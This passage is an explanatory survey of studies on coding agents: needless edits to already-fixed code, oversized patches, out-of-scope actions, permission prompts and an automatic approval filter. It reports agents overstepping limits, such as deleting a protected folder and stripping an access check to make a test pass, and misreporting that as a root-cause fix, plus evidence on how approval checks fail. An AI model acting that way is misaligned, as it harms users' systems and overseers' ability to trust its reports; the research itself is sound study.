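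Those numbers don't match the paper, where the same model goes from 60.5% to 88.5%. Seven took his figures from an earlier version of the study in the SRI Lab's blog post, as the paper only appeared in May, two months after his article. The earlier version used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 135 from AGENTbench, the researchers' own collection of tasks from newer, less well-known projects. It also covered a partly different set of models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The Claude models and GLM-5 left the code unchanged in about half the cases, and most of the other models did so in fewer than 30%.

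| GPT-5.4 mini | SRI Lab's blog post | FixedBench paper |
|---|---|---|
| Default instructions | 24% | 60.5% |
| Told to reproduce before patching | 30% | 47.5% |
| Allowed to abstain | 77% | 88.5% |

The different tasks could explain the gap only if they differed a great deal. If the 24% covers all 235 tasks, GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in about 56 of them. Even if all 56 came from SWE-bench, that would be 56% of the SWE-bench tasks, still short of the paper's 60.5%, and the model would have edited the code in every AGENTbench task. Reasoning effort is an unlikely explanation too, because it mattered little in the paper. Whatever the cause, Seven's 53-point improvement is nearly twice the improvement in the later, fuller study.

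The smaller improvement still supports much of his argument. A one-sentence change to the instructions alone raised GPT-5.4 mini from 36.5% to 88.5%, a bigger gap than the one between the best and worst models in the study. Training therefore can't be the whole explanation.

But instructions can't be the whole explanation either, because all the models received the same bug reports and behaved very differently. According to the SRI Lab, a model's score in the earlier version tracked its tendency to push back against nonsensical requests, as measured by another benchmark, BullshitBench, rather than its coding skill. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) describes a similar spread among agents that lack a fact they need. They usually invented a file or guessed a value, but how often they reported being blocked ranged from every trial to none, depending on the model. These differences must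 come from how each developer built and trained its model, though they don't show that rewards for patches were the cause.

The results on partly fixed code are the main problem for Seven's argument. If the right instruction brought out an existing ability to recognize sound code, it should have made models abstain more often on sound code and less often on broken code, but they abstained more often on both. Seven doesn't mention this problem, though the SRI Lab's post reports it. When the existing fix was wrong, Sonnet 4.6 submitted empty patches in 70% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 94%.

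The two sides agree on more than the titles suggest. Seven agrees that better training would help and that models can't reliably spot a false premise by themselves, and the researchers recommend the instruction as a stopgap. They still disagree, partly about who should have to foresee the problem. The SRI Lab objects that an autonomous agent shouldn't need a person to tell it that doing nothing is allowed. Seven thinks a well-designed workflow should include that instruction anyway, and the maker of a harness could add it once for all users.

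Both sides also have a commercial interest in their position. Two of the paper's five authors work for LogicStar, a company that offers automated software maintenance. LogicStar's *We Study Where Agents Fail. Then We Design Around It* (2026) presents FixedBench first in a list of weaknesses that the company's product addresses. Someone who builds the tools would benefit equally from arguing that the tools are fine and the instructions need work. These interests don't make the measurements wrong, and anyone could repeat the test because the researchers have published their instructions and the software versions they used.

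### Do newer models still do it?

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of FixedBench on newer models. Two studies from October 2026 come fairly close.

*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tested Google's Gemini models on code they had just written. A simulated user complained that the work was wrong, without naming a case that failed. When the complaint was mistaken, the right response was to leave the code alone or ask for an example. On one set of tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash edited files after 56% of the mistaken complaints, 3.6 Flash after 75%, 3.8 Flash after 80% and 4.0 Argon after 57.9%. These results give no sign that newer versions make such edits less often, but the samples were small, with only 20 tasks for 3.8 Flash.

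Bui also measured damage, which FixedBench doesn't. The edits broke the thing the user had complained about in only 5.0% of cases for 3.8 Flash and 7.9% for 4.0 Argon. If the same is true of already-fixed code, many of the needless edits in FixedBench probably added clutter rather than new bugs. Somebody still has to review and maintain that clutter.

Bui's remedy is for the agent to write down what it has checked, and how sure it is, before it reads the user's reply. This lowered the rate of needless edits to between 22.9% and 50%. In a separate test on reports and calculations, 89% of the documents were correct after the review when the agent wrote its record before reading the complaint, compared with 65% when it wrote the record afterwards and 58% with no record. Simply telling the agent to stand firm had the same drawback as Abstain or Fix. Under such instructions, Gemini 3.5 Flash left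 the code unchanged after 54 to 70% of justified complaints when work was still unfinished. With the written record, it attempted a repair after all 11 justified complaints.

The method would be harder to use on an ordinary bug report. An agent that starts from the report has no earlier checks to rely on and usually didn't write the code. Bui works at Google and tested only Google's models, so other companies' models may respond differently.

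The second study, *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on repair tasks with various obstacles. In one condition, as in FixedBench, the reported bug was already absent, and the agent was supposed to check the relevant behaviour and report the mismatch. Across the eight models, the share of correct responses in this condition was only 0.7 percentage points higher when agents had an extra tool for handing the problem to a person, a difference that could easily be chance.

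The agents' instructions help explain this result. Chen and colleagues told them to use the tool for lasting infrastructure problems, and a bug that has gone away isn't one. Still, the result suggests that giving an agent a general option to opt out does not replace telling it that this particular outcome is acceptable.

### From an absent bug to a bad setting

An agent that accepts the developer's request without checking its premise will make the same mistake in the web shop's timeout case as it does in these tests.

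With the reproduction instruction, Sonnet 4.6 edited the code in at least 28 of 200 runs despite recognizing that there was nothing to fix. This is probably the most useful result to apply to the timeout case, where a correct diagnosis may not be enough to prevent an edit either. An agent could work out that the staging value of 30 should be 30000 and still change the code if it treats delivering a patch as its job.

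FixedBench's rates don't apply here, because the timeout error still reproduces in staging. Checking the project's history, the other strong predictor of abstention, would not help much either, because it would show no recent fix. Needless edits therefore seem likely to be more common here than in FixedBench.

Agents may also make fewer unnecessary code edits when the fault is a bad setting than they do in FixedBench. An agent in FixedBench has nothing to show for its work if it abstains. Those that left the code alone were more likely to have added a test, which Gloaguen and colleagues interpret as a harmless outlet for the tendency to act. A bad setting gives the agent a better outlet, because it can correct the setting or tell the developer exactly which value to change. It is unknown which of these effects is stronger.

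The best instruction in the study, Abstain or Fix, would not help with the timeout. Under it, the agent reproduces the issue, stops if it is absent and otherwise fixes it. Because the timeout is present, the agent would try to fix it, with no indication in the instruction that the fix might lie outside the code. An instruction suited to this case would need to cover the cause of the error as well as its presence.

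FixedBench could be adapted to test this. A researcher could start from the correctly fixed code and break a setting that the program reads, to bring back the symptom in the bug report. The scoring would have to record changes to settings files, which the present filter probably ignores. Each task would also need a matching task in which the code causes the same symptom, because the partly fixed tasks show that an abstention rate means little without one. Finding suitable programs would be the hard part, because many of the projects in SWE-bench are libraries with few settings of their own. Most of the tasks would probably have to come from elsewhere.

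## How much of an agent's patch is unneeded

When the code does have a bug, the agent has to edit it, and two studies seem to disagree on how much of the edit is necessary. Zhu and colleagues found that models often rewrite far more than a bug requires. Goel and colleagues found that most of the code in agents' patches is needed, and that developers' own patches do no better on the same test.

### Small errors with a known repair

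Zhu and colleagues took 400 short Python functions from BigCodeBench, a public set of programming problems with tests. They planted one or two small errors in each, such as `<` instead of `<=` or a list index off by one, and kept a function only if it then failed its tests. Undoing the planted errors is the known minimal repair, and in half the tasks it changes a single token, meaning one name, number or symbol.

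One way to measure over-editing is to count the tokens a model inserted, deleted or replaced, divide by the length of the longer version of the function, and subtract the same figure for the known repair. Suppose a function has 100 tokens and one is wrong. The known repair replaces that token, so its figure is 1/100, or 0.01. If a model corrects the token and also adds 60 tokens of input checks, its figure is 61/160, or 0.38, and the excess is 0.37.

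Among repairs that passed the tests, the average excess was 0.195 across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.075 and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.395, so GPT-5.4's typical repair had about as much excess as the one in the example. Zhu, Chai and colleagues also report in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* that leading models often produce correct but over-edited solutions.

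Hard bugs don't explain the excess. Models fixed 87.4% of errors in slices (expressions that select part of a list), a higher rate than for other common kinds of error, yet those repairs had an average excess of 0.353.

The measure matches human judgment well. Three experienced developers compared pairs of working repairs, and in 94.8% of the decided cases they found the repair with less excess easier to review. But the measure also penalizes equally valid fixes that take a different approach. In a check of 100 bulky repairs, 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were legitimate alternatives and 4 were unclear.

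GPT-5.5 then sorted the 530 bulkiest working repairs from five models by what the model had added. A repair can appear in several rows.

| What the model did | Share of repairs |
|---|---|
| Added broad input checks or fallbacks | 64.2% |
| Solved the whole task again instead of patching it | 63.2% |
| Changed outputs or side effects | 34.7% |
| Added features, such as extra plotting | 23.6% |
| Added backup resources or hard-coded data | 3.2% |

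The third row is probably the most dangerous. In one task, a function was supposed to write each processor measurement on its own line, and GPT-5.5's repair wrote them all as a single list. The tests passed, but a program that read the file line by line would probably have failed.

### Removing one block at a time

Most real bugs have no known minimal repair, so Goel and colleagues needed another method. They collected 7,660 successful patches that 18 models wrote in GitHub's Copilot CLI. Of these, 6,728 came from SWE-bench Verified and the rest from DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks, most of which involve adding new features.

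They split each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines. For each block, they started from the finished patch, put that block's original lines back and reran the task's tests. If the tests failed, the block was needed. The score for a patch is

needed share = needed blocks ÷ all blocks.

They illustrate this with an invented function, `parse_date`, which should return `None` for an empty string but raises an error instead. The agent's patch has four blocks.

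| Block | Tests without it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Check the type of the input | Pass | Unneeded |
| Return `None` for an empty string | Fail | Needed |
| Rename a local variable | Pass | Unneeded |
| Write a debugging message to the log | Pass | Unneeded |

The needed share is 1/4. Real patches had a much higher share. On SWE-bench Verified, the average needed share for code was 0.887 for the models' patches and 0.864 for the developers'. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than developers, four showed no clear difference, and three, all versions of Gemini Flash, left more. On DeepSWE, the averages were 0.797 for the models and 0.785 for the developers.

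An average score of 0.887 means that, on average, about 11% of a patch's code blocks are unneeded, but this figure gives a patch with one block as much weight as a patch with ten. A successful patch with a single block always scores 1, because removing the block restores the bug. Across all the agents' patches, 3,987 of about 15,200 blocks (26%) were unneeded, compared with 33% for developers. Unneeded code is therefore concentrated in the larger patches, for both agents and developers.

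The method also misses unneeded changes inside a block. If an agent replaces a whole function to correct one symbol, the rewrite may form one continuous block. Removing that block brings back the bug, so the method counts the entire rewrite as needed. Zhu and colleagues' measure would show a large excess for the same patch.

This could account for some of the disagreement, though probably not much on SWE-bench Verified, where the median model changed 0.86 times as many lines of code as developers did. The way a model delivers its answer may matter more. The models in Zhu and colleagues' study returned the whole function, so rewriting a line took no more effort than copying it. An agent in Copilot CLI usually replaces selected passages in a file, so changing anything else takes extra effort. The two studies also mostly tested different models, and the newer ones may be more careful.

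### Why the patches are still twice as long

Counting every kind of file, the median model in Goel and colleagues' study changed 2.33 times as many lines as developers on SWE-bench Verified. Outside test files the ratio was 1.09. Tests made up 61% of the agents' extra edits, documentation 13%, code 21%, and comments and formatting the remaining 5%. ("Extra edits" here means the unneeded blocks plus all the test edits, which the method can't grade.)

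The ratio is 2.33 partly because SWE-bench stores the developer's tests separately from the fix. The ratio therefore compares the agent's code and tests with the developer's code alone.

Reviewers may welcome many of the added tests. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in the agents' patched code, and the agents' tests caught 68.1% of them, while existing tests in the same files caught 45.6%. But a test that detects changes to the code doesn't necessarily show that the code was right. For example, an agent that misread a setting's unit could write a test that passes only with the wrong unit. Among patches that edited tests, 52.0% contained only tests written after the last needed code edit, and just 8.7% had a test that the agent saw fail before the fix and pass afterwards.

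On DeepSWE, 58% of the extra edits were code, so the reassuring result about tests doesn't extend to larger jobs.

*Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar ratio, but with a different cause. It compares successful patches from 28 systems on the November 2025 SWE-bench Verified leaderboard with the developers' patches. The median system changed 122% more lines than the developers did, or about 2.2 times as many. Edits to tests or bug-reproduction scripts can't explain most of the difference, because the median system made such edits in only seven of its successful patches.

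The method of averaging may explain part of the difference. Luo and colleagues average the ratios from each task, so a small fix counts as much as a large one, while Goel and colleagues calculate their 0.86 from totals. Suppose a developer changes 2 lines in one task and 50 in another, while an agent changes 6 and 50. The ratios are 3 and 1, which average 2. But the agent changed 56 lines in total and the developer changed 52, a ratio of about 1.08.

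### A stricter check reverses the comparison with developers

Even if the tests pass without a block, it can do something useful that no test covers. To find such blocks, Goel and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol write small scripts that called the changed code and printed the results. They ran the scripts on the agent's version of the program, with and without the block, and on the developer's version.

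Of the 3,559 unneeded agent blocks that could be checked, 89% changed the program's behaviour, for example by raising or suppressing an error for some nearby input. With a second model, Claude Opus 5.5, the estimate was 81% on a smaller sample. Reviewers therefore can't assume these blocks are harmless and skip them.

The stricter check also counts a block as needed if its effect matches the developer's version. Suppose the type check in `parse_date` makes the function return `None` when the input is `None`, a case the tests don't cover. The block counts as needed if the developer's version also returns `None`, but still counts as unneeded if that version raises an error.

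| A block counts as needed if | Agents | Developers | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests fail without it | 0.887 | 0.864 | +2.3 |
| The tests fail, or its effect matches the developer's version | 0.925 | 0.970 | −4.5 |
| The tests fail, or it has any effect at all | 0.978 | 0.970 | +0.8 |

The sign flips because the second rule compares developers' patches with themselves. Any developer block that changes behaviour automatically matches, so the rule reclassified all 363 such blocks as needed, 84% of the developer blocks checked. Agents' blocks also had to match the developer's version, and only 35% did.

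The −4.5-point gap is therefore poor evidence that agents over-edit more than developers, since that rule can never count against developers. The third rule applies equally to agents and developers, but it is too generous, because an agent would get credit for suppressing an error that users needed to see. The count behind the second rule is more informative than the gap. For 1,586 of the agents' blocks, 45% of those checked, the developer's version behaved as if the block weren't there. Probably nobody asked for these changes in behaviour. Independent reviewers would be needed to find out how often developers make such changes, and Goel and colleagues have not yet collected human judgments.

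### Which steps write the unneeded code

Agents write most of the unneeded code while writing the fix, although developers sometimes assume it is left over from debugging, like print statements and abandoned experiments. Goel and colleagues traced each block to the last step that wrote it and had a language model label the step's purpose. Steps that wrote the fix produced 83% of the unneeded code, and steps that revised it produced 11%. Debugging steps wrote 154 of the 3,987 unneeded blocks, about 4%.

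In *TRIM*, Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues (2026) attribute unneeded edits to the agent's search for a fix instead. In their leading example, an agent repairing a memory leak in the Linux kernel made three rounds of edits. The first two failed and the third worked, but all three stayed in the patch. Only three of the patch's 21 changed lines were needed, and those three matched the human fix.

Some of this disagreement comes from labels. Goel and colleagues would probably label a failed first attempt as a fix step, because the agent meant it as the solution, while Mathai and colleagues call it a leftover from the search. But two of Goel and colleagues' results are evidence against the leftover explanation, at least on SWE-bench Verified. Code from the first fix was unneeded almost as often as code from revisions (25% versus 29%). And when they cut off 3,031 patches at the point where the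 agent's own tests first passed, the number of code blocks fell only from 7,419 to 7,269, so most of the unneeded code was already there. Kernel bugs may take more failed attempts, which would leave more unneeded code in the patch.

Stronger models didn't reliably write less unneeded code. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved almost the same share of SWE-bench Verified (80.6% and 81.4%), but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded blocks per task and Sonnet left 0.34. On DeepSWE, the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code.

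### Asking for a smaller patch

Zhu and colleagues' standard request ended with "Fix and complete my function", and a second version added "but keep as much of the original code as possible." The table shows results for five models with reasoning on, and the average for all 50 combinations.

| Model | Functions fixed: standard / added clause | Excess: standard / added clause |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% / 93.0% | 0.075 / 0.059 |
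| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% / 87.7% | 0.145 / 0.077 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% / 77.0% | 0.265 / 0.218 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% / 83.3% | 0.299 / 0.159 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% / 81.0% | 0.395 / 0.226 |
| Average of all 50 | 81.5% / 83.7% | 0.195 / 0.131 |

The clause reduced the excess in all 50 cases and raised the share of fixed functions in 40. Stricter wording reduced the excess further. With Qwen3-14B, the excess was 0.123 with the standard request, 0.074 with the clause, 0.035 with a request for the smallest possible patch, and 0.024 with a three-line limit. The share of functions fixed stayed between 79% and 81% throughout.

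The standard request may exaggerate the problem a little, because asking a model to "complete" a function suggests that something is missing, which could lead it to add extra code. Both versions use the word, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between them.

Luo and colleagues are much more pessimistic about such prompts. They sorted their 28 systems by whether the instructions asked for small patches. On average, patches were 209% larger than developers' when the instructions asked explicitly, 191% larger when they didn't ask, and 50% larger when they only hinted at small changes.

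This is weak evidence that the prompts don't work, because the systems also differed in their models, tools and procedures. A team whose agent writes bulky patches has more reason to add an explicit request, which would make the request look useless or harmful even if it helped. Zhu and colleagues changed only the clause, so their result is better evidence of its effect, though only for functions that average about ten lines. A controlled test on whole projects would be more conclusive. Goel and colleagues wrote two instructions for such a test, including one that tells the agent to undo any edit whose hypothesis turned out to be wrong, but they didn't run the test.

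Luo and colleagues found a larger difference between systems that revised their patches repeatedly and systems that didn't. The first group's patches were 406% larger than the developers', and the second group's were 96% larger. The same objection applies, since systems that revise may take on harder bugs.

### Training for smaller edits

Zhu and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in four ways, then tested it on kinds of error that were not in its training data. The last column shows its score on LiveCodeBench, a general coding test. Before training, it scored 32.6%.

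| Training | Functions fixed | Excess | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the known repairs | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Copying its own smallest working repairs | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preferring its smallest working repair to its largest | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Training the model to copy known repairs taught it to undo the errors it had seen, which helped little with new ones. Reinforcement learning gave the best balance. A repair that passed the tests received a reward of 0.1 minus its excess, and one that failed received −0.2, so a working repair with an excess above 0.3 received a lower reward than a failed one.

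When the model was rewarded only for passing the tests, it fixed 73.5% of the functions with an excess of 0.189, nearly four times as much. This is direct evidence that rewards can shape how large a model's edits are. The scoring theory of action bias also assumes that rewards shape editing, but it is about whether a model edits at all, which this result doesn't measure.

The same formula could reward making no edit. If a function were already correct, returning it unchanged would pass the tests with no excess and earn the full 0.1. Zhu and colleagues trained only on programs that failed their tests, so the model had no chance to learn to leave correct code unchanged. Adding correct functions to the training set would be an easy experiment.

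The trained model also made smaller edits on real Java bugs, changing an average of 35.3 tokens instead of 51.9. But it fixed 7.0% of those bugs, down from 7.4% before training.

Other work on training models with the same aim includes *PAFT* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) and *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). When Luo and colleagues applied the QiMeng-PRepair method to bugs in whole projects, it solved fewer tasks than the systems it was meant to improve.

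### Cleaning up afterwards

A team that uses a commercial model can't retrain it, but it can trim the patch before review. Goel and colleagues tried two ways to do this on SWE-bench Verified. In a self-audit, a model, usually the one that wrote the patch, looks at the finished patch and drops every change it can't justify. In pruning, a program removes each block of the patch in turn and leaves it out if the tests still pass. Pruning uses only the agent's own tests and the project's existing ones, which are available in normal work.

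| Method | Removed blocks that were unneeded | Unneeded blocks it removed | Patches that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 65.7% | 35.5% | 98.2% |
| Pruning with the agent's tests | 39.6% | 66.5% | 86.6% |
| Pruning with the agent's and the project's tests | 46.3% | 67.3% | 89.1% |
| Removing only what both self-audit and the fuller pruning would remove | 67.7% | 27.1% | 98.3% |

Pruning finds nearly twice as much of the unneeded code, but more than half of the code it removes is needed. Most of these mistakes are blocks whose behaviour no available test covers.

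The 89.1% figure also makes pruning look safer than it is. The method applied to only 2,495 of 6,724 patches, because most of the others had no test command that could run on its own. It never removes a patch's last block of code, so it could not change the 1,468 patches that had only one. All of the roughly 270 failures must have come from the other 1,027 patches, which means pruning broke about a quarter of the patches it could change.

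A tidier patch doesn't seem worth that unless a person checks each removal. The self-audit is safer to run automatically, but it leaves almost two-thirds of the unneeded code in place.

Letting a model rewrite the patch is riskier than letting it delete blocks. Luo and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to shorten patches from four systems, and each system lost 29 to 44 solved tasks. When Mathai and colleagues asked agents to minimize their own patches, 3.8% to 44.9% of the results behaved differently from the original patches or were longer.

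Specialized tools did better in their makers' tests. Mathai and colleagues' TRIM prunes a patch by first trying to remove everything the agent wrote between two test runs, then working down to single edits. It shortened patches by 18 to 33% with few new failures. Luo and colleagues trained a separate model, RECAP, to rewrite long patches as short ones. It cut the average patch size from 242% above the developers' to 4% above, and the systems solved at least as many tasks as before in almost every setting.

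RECAP's largest gains, 23 to 42 extra solved tasks per system, come from a mode that runs the benchmark's own tests and keeps the shorter patch only if it passes. This mode can therefore never lose a solved task, but a developer with a new bug doesn't have those tests.

### A small patch in the wrong place

All of these studies start from a real bug in the code, so none includes a case where no code should change. In the timeout case, the agent's one-line change would look close to ideal. If it altered one token in a 100-token function, its excess under Zhu and colleagues' measure would be 0.01, lower than the average for any of their 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Because staging fails without the line, pruning would keep it, and the agent could justify it in a self-audit. An agent told to preserve the original code would probably make the same edit.

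The studies' findings about what over-edits contain apply better to configuration and data faults than their rates do. Almost two-thirds of the bulkiest repairs added input checks or fallbacks, even though a tiny correction was available. An agent that makes such repairs would probably add a default currency when a record lacks one. Unrequested fallbacks can also do harm later, because if an agent fixing a real bug adds code that suppresses errors on nearby inputs, the next bad record may cause no error and nobody will know to look for it.

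The block-removal method could detect a misplaced edit if the researcher corrected the bad setting before removing the block and rerunning the tests. With staging's value corrected to 30000, the original code passes, which shows that the agent's edit was unneeded. The researcher would have to know about the bad setting in advance, so this would work for planted faults but not for patches collected from ordinary projects.

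## Tests of stated limits, approval prompts and filters

A team can limit the agent in advance, rather than trimming its patch afterwards, by stating what it may change, having a person approve its actions, or having another model check them. Researchers have tested all three methods, but mostly on actions that delete or expose something, and much less on needless edits to source code.

### How a benchmark detects out-of-scope actions

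OverEager-Bench, a benchmark by Qu and colleagues, contains 500 harmless tasks. Each task has traps, which are rules written in advance to detect particular out-of-scope actions, such as deleting a file of stored passwords. The benchmark logs the agent's commands and use of built-in tools, and compares the files before and after the run. It doesn't use a language model to judge runs. It counts a run as out of scope if the run sets off any trap, even if the agent also finished the task.

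The traps raise some false alarms. Two people checked 50 runs, including 25 that the rules had flagged. They confirmed 19 of the 25 flags and found no violations that the rules had missed, so the published rates are probably somewhat too high. Qu and colleagues trace the false alarms mainly to a faulty trap in tasks about timing conflicts between programs. In a repeat of the benchmark with Claude Code and the model GLM-4.6, those tasks account for about 11 of the 62 flagged runs.

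### With and without a statement of what is allowed

Every task comes in two versions, identical except that one includes a "Scope of consent" block listing what the agent may do. Users rarely write out such limits, and the aim is to test whether agents can work them out for themselves. If the benchmark always included the limits, a good score might show only that agents can follow a list.

Qu and colleagues first compared the two versions on 76 tasks in Claude Code:

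| Model | Out-of-scope runs with the statement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

All three differences are larger than chance would explain, but the effect was much smaller on the full set of 500 tasks. With GLM-4.6, Claude Code took an out-of-scope action in 14.4% of tasks with no stated limits, 12.2% of those with a hint in the project's README file, and 11.8% of those with explicit limits. The 2.6-point difference between no limits and explicit limits could easily be chance, but with about 167 tasks in each group, it is also compatible with a real reduction of nearly 10 points.

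The researchers picked the 76 tasks by hand and describe the larger effect as an upper limit for a sensitive group of tasks. In the full set, they also varied other factors, such as the wording of the request and the number of distracting files. The results for the 76 tasks weren't stable either. The MiniMax version without the statement had a rate of 21.1% on the first set of variations and 6.6% on a second. Stating the limits probably helps, but how much seems to depend heavily on the task.

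Qu and colleagues see the drop mainly as a problem for measurement. They argue that an agent given the statement stops working out the limits and instead matches its actions to the text. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, repeats this interpretation. But matching the text and understanding it would both reduce violations, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

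The distinction matters less to a developer, because a sentence that prevents out-of-scope actions is worth writing even if it makes the agent look more careful than it is. However, the sentence may not cover every case, and an agent can ignore it. In one task with explicit limits, OpenHands running GLM-4.6 deleted a folder containing a file marked "do not delete" and a database script that the company had to keep for legal reasons.

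Stricter wording can also prevent useful actions, as the Abstain or Fix instruction did with partly fixed code. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested agents that operate mobile phones. A four-step instruction to refuse any permission the task didn't strictly need almost eliminated unnecessary grants, but the agents also granted far fewer necessary permissions.

### Why some harnesses had lower rates

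The full benchmark covers about 7,500 runs with four harnesses and six models. Three of the models ran in every harness:

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

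Qu and colleagues describe OpenHands as a harness that asks before continuing and the other three as permissive, and they attribute the gap to this difference. But they had switched off interactive confirmation in all four harnesses, so nobody approved or refused anything during the runs. The gap must therefore come from something other than approval prompts, perhaps the harness's instructions or tools. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than the others, so its low rate of out-of-scope actions didn't come from doing less.

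The 27.7% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 is doubtful. The paper gives it as a share of 500 runs and reports 14 critical violations, the most serious kind. But it also reports that 8.8% of the runs had at least one, which would be 44 runs. The numbers would fit if there had been only about 159 runs. Claude Code's rates with the other two models are still well above those of OpenHands.

### An access check replaced by a comment

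Most of the benchmark's 24 kinds of task concern deleting files, collecting credentials, installing packages or changing shared systems. These tasks have little to do with code repair, so their rates are weak evidence of how often an agent would rewrite working code.

In one task, a test of an admin page fails with the message "unauthorized", and the user asks the agent to make it pass. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found that the function guarding the page rejected everyone. It rewrote the function to let everyone in, left a comment where the access check should have been, and reported that it had fixed the root cause. The original function was arguably faulty, so this is a code fault, but the example shows that a passing test can hide a serious loss of security.

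### One request with three possible limits

A much smaller, informal experiment tested what agents do when nobody has decided where a change belongs. Agents were asked to add an "expedite" option to a program with two queues, one for returns and one for the warehouse. Both queues use the same code to set priorities. One version of the request limited the option to returns, another approved it for both queues, and a third didn't specify. Given the third version, the agent was supposed to ask one question and stop.

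When the request stated the limit, the agents made the change in the required place in all 12 runs. When it didn't, they asked in five of nine runs and changed the code without asking in the other four. Two changed only the returns queue and two changed the shared code. All four passed every test, because the tests could check only existing behaviour, not a decision that nobody had made.

These samples show that both behaviours happen, but not how often. Even if the runs were independent, 12 out of 12 would be consistent with a true rate as low as about 74%, and 4 out of 9 with anything from about 14% to 79%. All the runs used versions of one invented request. The experimenter chose to count asking as correct, but the five agents that asked left the feature unfinished.

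A request to "fix the timeout" similarly leaves open whether the code or the setting determines the unit. An agent could choose either one and pass the tests in staging.

### Approving by habit

Permission prompts let a person refuse an action, but many people don't read them closely. Salerno, Gao and colleagues surveyed 107 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of these, 47.7% said they read the prompts carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Of the 16 people in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

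According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users aren't paying attention. They do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

Anthropic also ran an experiment that gives better evidence. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer would. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these prompts with an automatic filter.

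People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Those who approved each action separately blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and refused about 6% of the actions the task needed. They spent an average of 142 seconds on the 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each.

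Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. This reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the share of overreach the group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed those decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

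Yan's participants judged actions such as buying travel insurance, which are easier to understand than shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and prompts that didn't show what a command would do contributed to 31. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains.

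The approval prompt for the timeout edit would clearly show the one changed line. But it wouldn't show that production's value is 30000, so even a careful developer might approve the edit.

Fewer approval prompts don't always mean less supervision. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. A sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can work without asking, also reduces prompts, by 84% according to an Anthropic figure cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). People might then have more attention for the remaining prompts, but an agent can still edit the wrong source file inside a sandbox.

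### A model that approves actions

Claude Code's auto mode gives many approval decisions to a second model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this filter receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. A quick first check flags doubtful actions, and a slower one reassesses them.

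In Anthropic's tests, the filter wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the filter detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

The filter also blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed only six that they had refused. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production systems.

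When the filter wrongly blocks an action, the agent usually has to retry once. Claude Code goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so users are interrupted less often than with ordinary prompts. These figures come from the company that makes the filter.

### Screening bugs and patches at Google

A filter can also check the repair. In *Abstain and Validate*, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested two filters with Google's internal repair agent. The first uses only the bug report to predict how likely the agent is to fix the bug. If the predicted chance is below 50%, the agent doesn't attempt a repair.

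The second filter checks finished patches. It first runs builds and tests. A model then reads the bug report and the original files and describes what a correct fix should do. Finally, a model compares the patch with that description and scores it.

The researchers had the agent make 20 attempts at each of 174 reported bugs. An attempt succeeded if it passed a test that the agent hadn't seen.

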